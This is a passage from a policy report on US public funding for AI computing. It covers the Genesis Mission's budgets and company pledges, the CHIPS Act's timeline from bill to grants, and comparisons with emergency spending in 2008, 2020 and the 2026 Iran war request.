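(Skinner describes the Department of Energy's 278 awards alone as worth up to $5 billion. The competition behind them offered $293 million, so this is almost certainly the government-wide figure.)

The Pentagon's $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027 made up more than half of the itemized money, but Congress had not appropriated it. Its largest named project, a computing system for biosecurity, was to grow from $30 million in 2026 to $150 million in 2027. Agencies could plan around unappropriated money, but they could not sign contracts against it.

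It is harder to establish what the agencies gave up. The administration did propose large cuts elsewhere in its fiscal 2027 request, which would have reduced the Office of Science's budget by 13 percent, or $1.1 billion. Funding for environmental and biological research would have fallen by more than half, from $854 million to $396 million. The program for materials and chemistry would have lost 15 percent, and computing research only 1 percent. The administration requested $4 billion for NSF, down from about $8.8 billion.

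But these were requests, and Congress had turned down a similar one before. For fiscal 2026 the administration also sought to cut NSF by 55 percent, but negotiators from the two chambers agreed to cut it by 3.4 percent (Mervis, 2026, *Congress set to reject Trump's major budget cuts*). The proposed cuts for 2027 can't have paid for awards the department made in 2025 and 2026.

Any real trade-off in those years took place inside the agencies, where it is much harder to see. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, accused the department of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research, according to AIP. Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that AI tools help every field, so the mission takes nothing away from the research programs. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, has also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission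 Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The budget figures support Foster. Congress gave the Office of Science $8.24 billion in 2025 and $8.25 billion in 2026, so a grant for an AI project generally left less for something else. The size of the "tax" depends on how many Genesis projects the department would have funded anyway, perhaps under another name. If IFP is right that the challenges mostly came from existing research, that number could be large and the tax fairly small.

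In a more troubling case, NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). The report doesn't connect the money to Genesis, but it suggests that an administration can withhold more from one agency's research than Genesis distributed in its first two rounds.

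### What companies contributed

The department also turned to the companies that build AI. In February 2026 it set up a consortium whose members contribute computing, software or expertise in return for access to government data and laboratories. Pledges exceeded $800 million by July. By October, 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The total had reached $2.5 billion by late November.

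Nvidia's pledge alone was larger than the department's first two rounds of awards combined. However, the pledges consist mostly of AI tools and computing credits. Google's $40 million, for example, was in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to meter their models. If companies value these contributions at list price, they cost the companies less than the headline figure. The credits are useful to a biologist who wants to run a commercial model, but the department can't use them to hire staff or build a data center. They also leave the suppliers in control of the hardware, which matters if a federal program is meant to give the government computing of its own.

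### The contest over fiscal 2027

The department needed money from Congress to buy its own machines. In April 2026 it requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would coordinate Genesis and support several AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Gil had been arguing for new machines for months. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country needs "a new generation of AI supercomputers" alongside the department's existing machines, which it built for high-precision simulation.

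Even this request involved little new money. According to a footnote in the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026), the $1.2 billion would have come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law. The Office of Science would also have shrunk by almost as much as the new office received, so total funding for the department's science offices would have risen by only 1 percent. The administration needed a law even to reuse old money, and Congress had its own plans for the infrastructure funds. It had moved some to nuclear energy projects in the fiscal 2026 bill, as Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) complained.

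The House bill gave the new office no money. Instead, it raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion, $275 million more than the year before, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). House appropriators also refused $10 million for a new Office of Fusion but gave the existing fusion program more than the administration had requested, so cost is unlikely to have been their objection. They seem to have preferred existing offices, and perhaps did not want to reward a request that paid for AI by cutting other sciences.

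The Senate rejected the $1.2 billion too. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the Senate's November draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. That is less than 40 percent of the request, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same things. If the final law includes this sum, which Wilkinson describes as a ceiling, it could also keep the department from redirecting more of its research money to Genesis, which is how the department started the mission.

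Gil told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding" and called Congress an indispensable partner in a decade-long effort. The department had made this case harder to argue in April, when its chief of staff, Carl Coe, said that "we need a lot more" but struggled to define how much, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026). IFP supports more money for the mission if the department picks fewer goals with measurable results. That condition seems reasonable, since appropriators can't judge whether $1.2 billion is enough for a programme with no stated total cost. But some laboratories would lose out if the department narrowed its goals, and their representatives in Congress would probably object.

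### What stopgaps and shutdowns do to a new effort

The mission has run on stopgap funding for much of its existence. The autumn 2025 shutdown ended on 12 November, twelve days before Trump signed the order, so it did not interrupt Genesis directly. If he had signed it in October, most of the officials responsible for carrying it out might have been on unpaid leave. During a funding lapse, an agency without available appropriations must stop most work and can't make new awards. The Office of Science has some protection because its appropriations remain available until spent, so its laboratories can keep working for a while on leftover money.

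The department made the first awards in December, during the stopgap that followed the shutdown. It could do so because the reconciliation money was not subject to the stopgap and much of the other work continued existing research. Congressional negotiators did not agree on full-year research funding for fiscal 2026 until early January, more than three months into the fiscal year. The open competition began in March, after the full-year money had arrived. This timing is consistent with the limits of a stopgap, although a competition of that size would have taken months to prepare anyway.

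Fiscal 2027 has begun the same way, with the department operating at its 2026 funding level until 11 December. The Office of Science had $8.25 billion in 2026, so it can keep paying for AI research grants. The Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum had no appropriation in 2026, so it receives nothing under the stopgap. A stopgap therefore sustains the part of Genesis that the president assembled from existing programs but delays the part that needs new hardware.

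The wait will probably continue into 2027. On 8 December, three days before the deadline, House appropriators introduced another stopgap that would last until 19 March (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were preparing a much larger package, which would combine funding into early 2027 with the annual defense policy bill, a farm bill and other measures. They were also trying to negotiate a limit on money for offensive operations against Iran in return for funds to replace munitions. House conservatives opposed the package and called for a simple extension at current spending levels.

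Either plan would leave the decision on the AI office to the next Congress. If the House date holds, the stopgaps will have covered 170 days, almost half of the fiscal year, and the department will have waited 350 days for an answer to its April request. If the cost of a frontier training run doubles every year, a sum that would have paid for one on 1 October will pay for about 70 percent of one on 19 March.

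### Genesis and the price of one cluster

Nvidia's chief executive estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt-scale AI data center costs at least $50 billion. Every sum connected with Genesis is small by comparison.

| Sum | Amount ($bn) | Share of a $50 billion cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | 0.47 | 0.9% |
| First two award rounds | 0.61 | 1.2% |
| Request for the AI and quantum office | 1.2 | 2.4% |
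| Companies' pledges | 2.5 | 5% |
| Agencies' pledges | 5 | 10% |

The rows can't be added up because the agencies' pledges include some of the award money. The two largest rows total $7.5 billion, close to the $8 billion price of the cluster that a $500 million training run implies. But no official could put all of that money into one machine, because about 15 agencies and a similar number of companies control it, and much of it consists of credits, multiyear grants and funds that Congress has not provided.

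The $1.2 billion request is the more realistic comparison, because a single office would have controlled it. At a few hundred million dollars each, the money could have rented the computing for several frontier runs if a company had been willing to lease a large enough cluster. The department planned to spend it on supercomputers for scientists instead. Its budget documents also mention building "frontier models for science and energy," which are specialized models trained on scientific data. Most should need far less computing than a leading general-purpose model.

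Because companies spend so much more on computing than the government can, IFP suggests that the department consider coordinating research and reducing risks for others instead of trying to lead on its own. This is sensible advice for the department's current budget. A president who wanted the government to train frontier models itself would need many times more money than the Genesis order has redirected.

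## The CHIPS Act from proposal to payment

In the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry, roughly the price of a gigawatt-scale AI data center. Most of the money was meant to help private companies build chip plants in the United States. The country's share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 36 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2020, and legislators in both parties wanted to reverse the decline. Even so, more than four years passed between the first bills and the first grant for a commercial plant.

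### From bill to law

Members of Congress introduced the first CHIPS bills in June 2020. Parts of them went into the annual defense policy act, which became law on 1 January 2021. The act authorized the Commerce Department to subsidize chip plants and research but provided no money. The Senate passed a bill with the funding in June 2021, but the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors, CHIPS for America, and Appropriations* shows that the funding was still only a proposal in January 2022. President Biden signed the appropriation on 9 August 2022, 26 months after the first bills were introduced.

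Much of that time went into design. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023) lists the questions Congress had to settle, such as whether to offer grants, loans or tax breaks, which kinds of chips to favor, and how to stop companies from passing the money to shareholders or investing it in China. A subsidy for AI companies would raise most of these questions again.

Congress provided the money as an emergency supplemental. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHIPS Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* gives the purpose as "rapid implementation" of the programmes already authorized. New plants would come too late to relieve the chip shortage at the time, and the emergency label mainly kept the $52.7 billion outside the limits on annual spending.

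### Several years' money in one law

The law gave $39 billion to plants and $11 billion to research, both through the Commerce Department. The remaining $2.7 billion was for a Pentagon network of university prototyping labs ($2 billion), work with foreign governments ($500 million) and training ($200 million). These are the amounts that became available each year, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Plants | Research | Other | Total |
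|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 24,000 |
| 2023 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 525 | 7,525 |
| 2024 | 5,000 | 1,300 | 525 | 6,825 |
| 2025 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 550 | 6,650 |
| 2026 | 5,000 | 1,600 | 550 | 7,150 |
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 550 | 550 |
| Total | 39,000 | 11,000 | 2,700 | 52,700 |

More than half of the total was advance appropriations, money that Congress provides in one law but that agencies can't commit until a later fiscal year begins. This suited the length of the projects. A new chip plant takes two to five years to start operating, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some of the subsidized projects run until 2033. Because the later years' money was already in law, companies did not have to count on further votes in Congress. Commerce could negotiate over the whole sum without waiting for the late budgets and stopgap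 funding bills of those years.

The $24 billion for fiscal 2022 arrived with seven weeks of that year left. The late start did no harm, because the plant and research money stays available until Commerce spends it. A shortage of funds never delayed the awards. By September 2024, $29 billion for plants had become available, but Commerce had not yet completed any awards for commercial plants.

But advance appropriations don't bind a later Congress. In 2024 Congress assigned up to $3.5 billion of the plant money to the Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Commerce then dropped a planned competition for research facilities, partly because of this change, according to *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*, a status report by the department's inspector general.

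### The three intervals

| Step | Date | Months since first bills |
|---|---|---|
| First CHIPS bills | June 2020 | 0 |
| Authorization | 1 January 2021 | 7 |
| Appropriation | 9 August 2022 | 26 |
| Call for applications | 28 February 2023 | 33 |
| First preliminary terms with a company | 11 December 2023 | 42 |
| First final award for a commercial plant | 24 September 2024 | 51 |
| Four largest awards | 15 November to 20 December 2024 | 53–54 |
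| First project certified complete | June 2025 | 60 |

The CHIPS Act took 26 months to go from proposal to law and another 25 to reach its first award, a small one of $123 million to Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota. Intel had won up to $3 billion under the Secure Enclave program eight days earlier, and Commerce had signed its first research agreement in November 2023. Counting either of these as the first award would shorten the second interval, by up to ten months.

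The third interval was short because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had started building its Phoenix plant before the CHIPS Act became law. Commerce, which had awarded $2.9 billion toward the plant, certified it as complete in June 2025, nine months after the first award. Micron's planned memory-chip plant in Clay, New York, is a better guide to how long the process takes when construction follows the award. Micron received its award in December 2024, started work in January 2026 and now expects to open the plant in the third quarter of 2030, more than five and a half years after the award.

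Payments began around the end of 2024. Commerce had paid out $6 billion by July 2025 and $13.1 billion by April 2026, which was 42 percent of the grants it had awarded, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Intel received $7.9 billion of that, largely after Commerce exempted the company from its remaining milestones. Excluding Intel, companies had received only about 22 percent of their grants, almost four years after Congress provided the money.

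### A tax credit without an award decision

The CHIPS Act also created a tax credit, separate from the $52.7 billion. A company that built a plant to make chips or chipmaking equipment could claim 25 percent of its qualifying investment. The 2025 reconciliation law raised the rate to 35 percent. Construction must begin before the end of 2026. Companies can treat the credit as a tax payment, so even those that owe little tax can benefit.

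For most projects the credit is worth more than the grant. GAO found that awards covered between 4.6 and 38.8 percent of a project's expected cost, with a median of 14.2 percent. For a $10 billion plant whose costs all qualified, the median grant would be about $1.4 billion, and the credit would be $3.5 billion at the current rate of 35 percent. The credit's total cost also has no ceiling. About $90 billion of qualifying investment would cost the Treasury as much in credits as all the plant grants so far, and companies have announced over $600 billion of investment. Some of the announced plants will start too late to qualify or never be built, but the credit will probably be the larger subsidy overall.

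It was also available more than 20 months before the first grant for a commercial plant, since equipment that entered service from January 2023 could qualify. Officials did not have to choose recipients or negotiate with them.

But a company can't claim the credit until its plant or equipment is in service, so it has to finance construction some other way. The government also gives up the bargaining power it had with grants, when Commerce could offer a modest contribution to a plant already under construction and ask the company to commit to a second and third. A similar credit for data centers could help private AI companies quickly, but it would not give the government any computers.

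### What slowed the grants

The fullest account of the delay comes from three founders of the CHIPS office, Mike Schmidt, Todd Fisher and Sara Myers, in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* They were defending their own work, but they described the problems in some detail, and official dates support the outline of their account.

Commerce had no office to run the programme until Schmidt, the office's first employee, started in September 2022. For several months, five permanent staff and up to 30 people on loan from other parts of the department designed the programme. They had plenty of money for administration, about $780 million, and hired quickly by government standards, reaching 100 people by June 2023. They still had to invent every procedure, including how to judge applications and decide the size of a grant.

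The call for applications took six months to prepare. By Schmidt's account, the office spent half of that time writing it and half negotiating the text with other agencies. NASA wanted it to say that Commerce would fund semiconductor investments in space as well as on Earth.

The companies were then slower than Commerce expected. Intel's last application arrived in September 2023, about six months after the call for applications. Commerce made its first offers to the biggest chipmakers around Thanksgiving, and bargaining over the size and timing of grants lasted until the following spring. Fisher thought this bargaining was the longest part of the negotiations. The makers of the most advanced chips had asked for more than $70 billion and ended up with about $25 billion.

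Preliminary terms did not bind either side, and the contracts proved harder than the office had hoped. Federal agencies usually keep wide discretion to stop funding or demand money back. The companies were planning investments that would last more than ten years, and they didn't know who would run the CHIPS office in the later years. Schmidt and Fisher spent days at TSMC's headquarters going through the legal details. When Schmidt asked how Japan's contract compared, a TSMC lawyer replied that there wasn't one, and that Japan paid after the company sent evidence of its investment. Schmidt suspected that the real system was more complicated.

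According to dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the four largest recipients, Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung, each waited seven to eight months between preliminary terms and a final award. The median for all 19 companies was about five months.

Critics at the time mostly blamed the conditions attached to the money, especially a requirement that companies seeking large grants plan childcare for their workers. Schmidt says childcare took up perhaps 30 minutes in hundreds of hours of negotiation. Rules that other institutions controlled caused more trouble. The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay the local prevailing wage. Commerce had encouraged companies to start building before they had awards, so accepting a grant could mean checking the past wages of as many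 as 20,000 workers who had since left the site.

Environmental review was a similar risk, because opponents could sue and a judge could demand more analysis. Congress removed much of it by exempting certain projects from review. Biden signed the exemption on 2 October 2024, according to the National Governors Association's *CHIPS and Science Act*, eight days after the first award for a commercial plant. The exemption did not cover Micron's plan to fill in more than 200 acres of New York wetlands.

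Commerce then finished most of the work in a rush. MeriTalk's *Commerce Finalizes More CHIPS Awards, Proposes New Deals* describes the department hurrying to complete awards before Donald Trump, who had criticized the programme, took office. After the November election, Commerce announced the four largest awards within five weeks, with grants worth $25.3 billion. Like the Pentagon in September 2026, it moved fastest when it had little time left to act.

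### Did the delay matter?

The slow payments protected taxpayers. Companies covered their own costs until they proved that they had reached a milestone, such as installing equipment or meeting a production target. Only then did Commerce pay, and it could demand money back if a company failed to finish. In February 2025 Intel postponed the opening of its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030, citing demand. If Commerce had paid Intel's $1.5 billion grant for the plant at the start, the money would have been spent years before the plant opened.

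Chip plants also take years to build whatever the government does, and TSMC kept building its first Phoenix plant while Commerce wrote rules and negotiated. Fisher points out that a private equity firm might close five or six significant deals in a year, using lawyers and procedures it already has. By that standard, Commerce moved quickly, starting from nothing and awarding about $34 billion in under two and a half years.

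But some companies did wait for the money. Local media reported in January 2022 that GlobalFoundries was holding back construction plans for a second New York plant until the CHIPS Act passed. In January 2024 TSMC postponed its second Arizona plant by at least a year, partly because of uncertainty about its grant. Samsung postponed full production in Texas and, according to industry media, urged the government to pay faster.

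Companies that want subsidies have a reason to blame delays on the government, so these explanations deserve some skepticism. Shortages of skilled workers held up TSMC's first plant. TSMC later moved its second plant up from 2028 to 2027 because customers wanted more AI chips. On this evidence, customer demand affected construction schedules at least as much as the timing of grants did.

### After the change of president

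Trump took office three days after Commerce announced the last of the Biden-era awards. In March 2025 he urged Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and use the remaining money to reduce debt, but Congress did not. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said grants of 4 percent or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate. Only two of the 40 projects had grants of 5 percent or less.

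The signed awards for plants mostly survived. By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found none that Commerce had publicly cancelled or cut. TSMC and Micron got below Lutnick's 4 percent by promising to invest more, and Micron's grant rose by $275 million. Payments also continued. GlobalWafers received $200 million in June 2025, about half of its grant, according to The Star's *GlobalWafers has received $200 million from CHIPS Act for US projects* (2025).

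Even so, the contracts were negotiable, and by April 2026 Commerce had amended the awards of 14 companies. Some amendments removed childcare requirements, and one postponed two projects by two years so that the company could add a third elsewhere. Commerce took shares in Intel and, in exchange, dropped the milestones the company had not yet reached. Intel has therefore received its whole grant, including the money for Ohio. In October 2026 Commerce agreed to let GlobalFoundries move up to $955 million within its award, as Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment* reports. Commerce had originally awarded the same amount for one of the company's New York projects, so the money may have moved from that project to modernizing and expanding existing plants.

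Companies with only preliminary terms did worse. Twelve of them still had no final award in June 2026, including Wolfspeed, which had been in line for up to $750 million. At least two, Bosch and Powerex, had awards by mid-July.

The Commerce Department cancelled most of the research program in 2025. The main part was a national semiconductor research center, which Commerce had chosen a nonprofit, Natcast, to run with awards of $7.4 billion. In August the department told Natcast that its creation had violated federal law and that their agreement was void. Natcast laid off all its employees and closed the next month. Commerce recovered most of what it had paid but lost $64.1 million in closing costs. In December it ended a $285 million award for an institute on computer simulations of chip manufacturing because, officials said, the award did not fit the administration's priorities.

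In all, Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion in research awards out of the $11 billion Congress had provided. By July 2026 it had spent only about 5 percent of the $11 billion. GAO estimated that restarting the research center meant losing two or more years of planning. It also found that Commerce still had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed that it needed one.

The contracts for plants were probably safer because large companies had bargained hard over when the government could withdraw and were already building in many states. If so, the months Commerce spent on legal terms were partly justified. But even with a signed award, one company working on chip packaging was paid nothing for milestones it completed from May 2025 onward, and it stopped work in February 2026.

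The cancelled money did not return to the Treasury. As AIP noted, Congress had set no deadline for spending the research funds, so the new administration could use them for its own projects without another vote. It reopened the programme in September 2025 with a broad call for proposals, and by the following July it had made three awards worth $900 million, each in return for shares. More awards followed, including up to $389 million for four companies (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026) and up to $100 million for a quantum computing company (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, 2026). These awards came considerably faster than the first round of plant awards, partly because the office and the money already existed.

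### What carries over to AI

A federal AI programme could avoid some of these delays. Nvidia sells finished chips, so an agency buying them would not have to work out how large a subsidy would persuade a company to build a factory. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy already have purchasing staff, although neither has bought a cluster of this size. If Congress instead chose to subsidize private AI companies, officials would face much the same bargaining as the CHIPS office did.

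Milestone payments would help less. Chipmakers could pay for construction first because they would own the plants and sell their output, and the typical grant covered only about a seventh of the cost. If the government wanted to own a cluster, it would have to pay the full cost. The entire $39 billion for plants would not have bought one gigawatt-scale data center at the price Nvidia's chief executive gave in 2025.

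Delay also does more harm with AI chips than with a chip plant. A two-year delay in opening would use up a tenth of the life of a plant that runs for 20 years, while storing AI chips for two years until builders finish the data center would waste half their life if they stay useful for four. An agency that had not yet ordered its chips would lose less, since it could buy a newer model, but it would still fall behind the frontier. At the recent rate of growth, the cost of a frontier run would more than quadruple in the 25 months that Commerce took to make its first award for a commercial plant.

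Congress could use advance appropriations to pay for replacement chips, a problem that the Pentagon's AI request left unsolved. It could fund a first cluster and its successor in the same law, with the second sum becoming available three years later. But a new president might have other plans for the second sum, as happened with Natcast's funding. If Congress funded an AI programme in January 2027 and officials worked at the pace of the CHIPS office, they would sign the first award in February 2029, a month after the next president took office.

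## Emergency spending in 2008, 2020 and 2026

Congress labelled the CHIPS money as emergency spending but still took 26 months to provide it. In 2008 and 2020 it approved far larger sums in less than two weeks. Those two cases are the best evidence of how fast Washington could pay for an AI programme if legislators agreed that it was urgent. In 2026 the White House also requested emergency funding, mainly for the war with Iran, but Congress had not approved it more than five months later.

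### The bank rescue of 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and banks nearly stopped lending to each other. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft bill, asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets nobody else wanted. President Bush, the leaders of both parties in Congress and both presidential candidates supported a rescue.

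The House rejected it anyway on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205. An election was five weeks away, and voters were furious at the idea of bailing out Wall Street. Two-thirds of Republicans voted no, along with 95 Democrats. The S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent that day, its worst day since the crash of 1987.

The Senate then attached the plan to an unrelated bill on mental health insurance, added more than $100 billion in tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance, and passed it on 1 October by 74 to 25. The House passed it two days later by 263 to 171, and Bush signed it that afternoon. The process took 13 days, only four of them because of the failed vote.

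"Break the Glass," a paper two Treasury officials wrote in April 2008, set out options for a banking crisis. It favored buying mortgage assets and listed buying shares in banks as an alternative. After the law passed, the Treasury decided that pricing and buying the assets would take too long and switched to shares. It could switch because Congress had let the secretary buy almost any financial instrument if that would help stabilize markets. On 13 October the Treasury offered nine large banks the same terms, and on 28 October, 25 days after the law passed, it paid eight of them $115 billion.

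The headline figure overstates what Congress gave away. The Treasury could use only $350 billion before Congress had a chance to block the rest. It eventually paid out about $440 billion and recovered most of it as banks repaid the government. The government would not recover money spent on AI chips this way, because chips lose most of their value within a few years.

### The CARES Act

President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March 2020, and Senate Republicans introduced the CARES Act on 19 March. Democrats blocked it twice while they bargained for more money for hospitals and the unemployed, and for closer oversight of loans to big companies. The Senate then passed it 96 to 0 on 25 March. The House approved it two days later, and Trump signed it the same day, eight days after its introduction. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the act would add $1.7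 trillion to deficits. The better-known figure of more than $2 trillion includes the full value of the loans.

On 3 April, a week after the signing, banks began making forgivable loans to small businesses from a $349 billion fund. They had committed all of it by 16 April. The Small Business Administration moved this quickly by using lenders that already knew their customers. It also accepted a lot of fraud, because checking applications carefully would have delayed the loans.

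No AI purchase could match that pace. A bank has more capital as soon as the Treasury's payment arrives, and a restaurant can pay its staff as soon as it has the loan, so in both cases the first award produces results almost immediately. A data center takes much longer to start working, however quickly the government pays.

### Operation Warp Speed

The CARES Act also helped pay for Operation Warp Speed, which was much closer to a technology project. Trump announced the program on 15 May 2020. Under it, the health department and the Pentagon would work with companies to produce Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, with the aim of having 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021.

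Warp Speed began with almost $10 billion that Congress had already provided through the CARES Act and other emergency laws, so creating it did not require another vote. Those laws provided more than $6.5 billion for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department's office for developing medicines against pandemics and attacks, and $3 billion for research at the National Institutes of Health. The CARES Act also gave the health secretary wide discretion over billions more. By October the budget had grown to about $18 billion, partly because the department drew on a fund that Congress had set up to support hospitals.

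Officials did not know which vaccine would work, so they backed six candidates, two for each of three technologies, and ordered doses in advance:

| Company | Order announced (2020) | Value ($bn) | Doses (m) | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 21 May | up to 1.2 | 300 | none |
| Novavax | 7 July | 1.6 | 100 | July 2022 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 22 July | 1.95 | 100 | 11 December 2020 |
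| Sanofi and GSK | 31 July | up to 2.1 | 100 | none |
| Johnson & Johnson | 5 August | 1.0 | 100 | 27 February 2021 |
| Moderna | 11 August | 1.5 | 100 | 18 December 2020 |

These orders totaled about $9.4 billion. Two of the six vaccines never won American authorization and a third arrived too late to matter much, but the other three met the need. Most of the companies received money for trials and manufacturing up front, so they could make doses before the trials ended. Pfizer paid for its own development, and the government owed the company nothing until it delivered an authorized vaccine. Several of the deals were other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard procurement rules.

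The CARES Act was signed eight days after it was introduced. Three days later, on 30 March, the health department announced a $456 million award to Johnson & Johnson for a vaccine. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine 256 days after the award. The full period, from the bill's introduction to the authorization, was slightly shorter than the time Congress needed to pass the fiscal 2026 defense appropriations.

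Those figures somewhat overstate the government's performance. The Johnson & Johnson award was quick because it expanded an existing partnership with BARDA, and the first authorized vaccine, Pfizer's, did not depend on federal development money. Moderna is a fairer test. BARDA announced its first award to Moderna on 16 April, 20 days after the CARES Act became law, and regulators authorized the vaccine 246 days after the award. But scientists had been working on the underlying technology for decades, and Moderna's vaccine was already in human trials when Congress passed the act. Warp Speed also missed its delivery targets. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then.

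An AI version of Warp Speed would probably make less difference than the original. Vaccine companies had good reason not to build production lines for products that might fail their trials, and the government removed that risk. AI companies are already building data centers at their own expense because they expect paying customers. An advance order might get the government priority access or a model built to its specifications, but it would speed up construction only if a lack of money was holding the companies back. Warp Speed's $18 billion would also buy only about a third of a gigawatt-scale data center at the price Nvidia's chief executive gave in 2025.

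Backing several companies carries over better. If officials could not tell which company would build the best model, they could order from several and pay most of the money on delivery, as they did with Pfizer.

### The Iran war request

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The administration first considered asking for more than $200 billion to pay for the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that officials had reduced the figure, largely because the new defense budget request already included $350 billion for weapons and industry through reconciliation.

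The White House sent its request on 24 June, 116 days after the war began. According to Breaking Defense's *White House sends $87.6B supplemental to Congress, with $67B for defense* (2026), members of Congress had spent months pressing the Pentagon for it because they expected it to pass faster than the annual budget or a reconciliation bill. The head of the Navy had warned in early May that without more money he would have to start changing training and operations in July.

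By then the war had little support. The day before the request arrived, the Senate, after nine failed attempts, voted 50 to 48 to block further military action against Iran, according to Arab News' *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). The request also covered much more than the war, including $11 billion for farmers, $1.4 billion to fight Ebola and $1 billion to renovate Penn Station in New York, according to Xinhua's *White House asks Congress for 87.6 bln USD funding* (2026).

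Only a little over a third of the money was for the war itself. *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated the war's share at $32.7 billion across all agencies. It matched each item to its likely purpose and to the White House's statement that the war had cost the Pentagon about $30 billion. CSIS separately estimated the war's cost at about $40 billion, including repairs to damaged bases, which the request left out. Both estimates involve guesswork, because the Pentagon gave almost no detail. Of the $21 billion for munitions, for example, CSIS assigned $7.6 billion to the war and the rest to preparing for other conflicts.

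On either estimate, the first four months of the war cost less than the $46 billion the Pentagon wanted for AI computing.

Democrats immediately opposed the request. Chris Coons, their leading member on the Senate's defense spending panel, promised to vote against it if it was "a backdoor to authorizing the war," according to his office's *Ranking Member Coons opposes initial supplemental budget request* (2026). Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, pointed out that the Pentagon still had over $100 billion unspent from the 2025 reconciliation law. In the House, Rosa DeLauro made a similar complaint about the $1 trillion the Pentagon had received for 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Trump Asks Congress for $67 Billion for His War of Choice* (2026). Having that much money available makes it harder for an agency to convince opponents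 that it faces an emergency.

House Republicans then turned to reconciliation. The House Budget Committee advanced a $95 billion plan in mid-July, as ABC News' *House Republicans' $95 billion Iran war package clears first hurdle* (2026) reports, and the House adopted it on 22 July by 216 votes to 214. It included $60 billion for the Pentagon, $12 billion for farmers and $10 billion tied to new voting rules. Some conservatives disliked it because it had no spending cuts to offset its cost, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026), and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, would not commit to it. Because it was only a budget resolution, the House and Senate would still have had to write and pass a bill.

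They had not done so when Republicans lost both chambers in the November elections. *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes hours of meetings among Senate Republicans that produced no clear plan for a last defense package. So many House Republicans were missing votes that the party sometimes had no working majority.

The remaining option was a deal with Democrats. Several Democratic senators wanted to use the stopgap funding bill due by 11 December to cut off money for the war, but Quigley (2026) thought Republicans were unlikely to agree (*Democrats mulling Iran war funding cutoff strategy*). By 23 November, however, the two sides were discussing a trade. Without one, the Pentagon might get no additional money in 2026, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Republicans Weigh Limits On Trump's Iran War* (2026).

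Democrats would vote for billions of dollars to replace weapons in return for a ban on offensive operations that Congress had not authorized (Rainey 2026, *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*). Republicans seemed willing to accept some limits on offensive operations but refused to restrict the naval blockade of Iranian ports (Henderson 2026, *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits*). The talks were still going on when Political Wire's *Top Republicans Eye a Deal to Restrict Iran War Funding* (2026) appeared on 6 December.

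| | Bank rescue (2008) | CARES Act (2020) | Iran war request (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the emergency | 15 September | 13 March | 28 February |
| Request or bill | 20 September | 19 March | 24 June |
| Law | 3 October | 27 March | none by 6 December |
| Proposal to law | 13 days | 8 days | 165 days without a law |
| Law to first award | 25 days | 7 days | – |
| Amount | $700 billion | about $1.7 trillion | $87.6 billion |

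### What the request left out for AI

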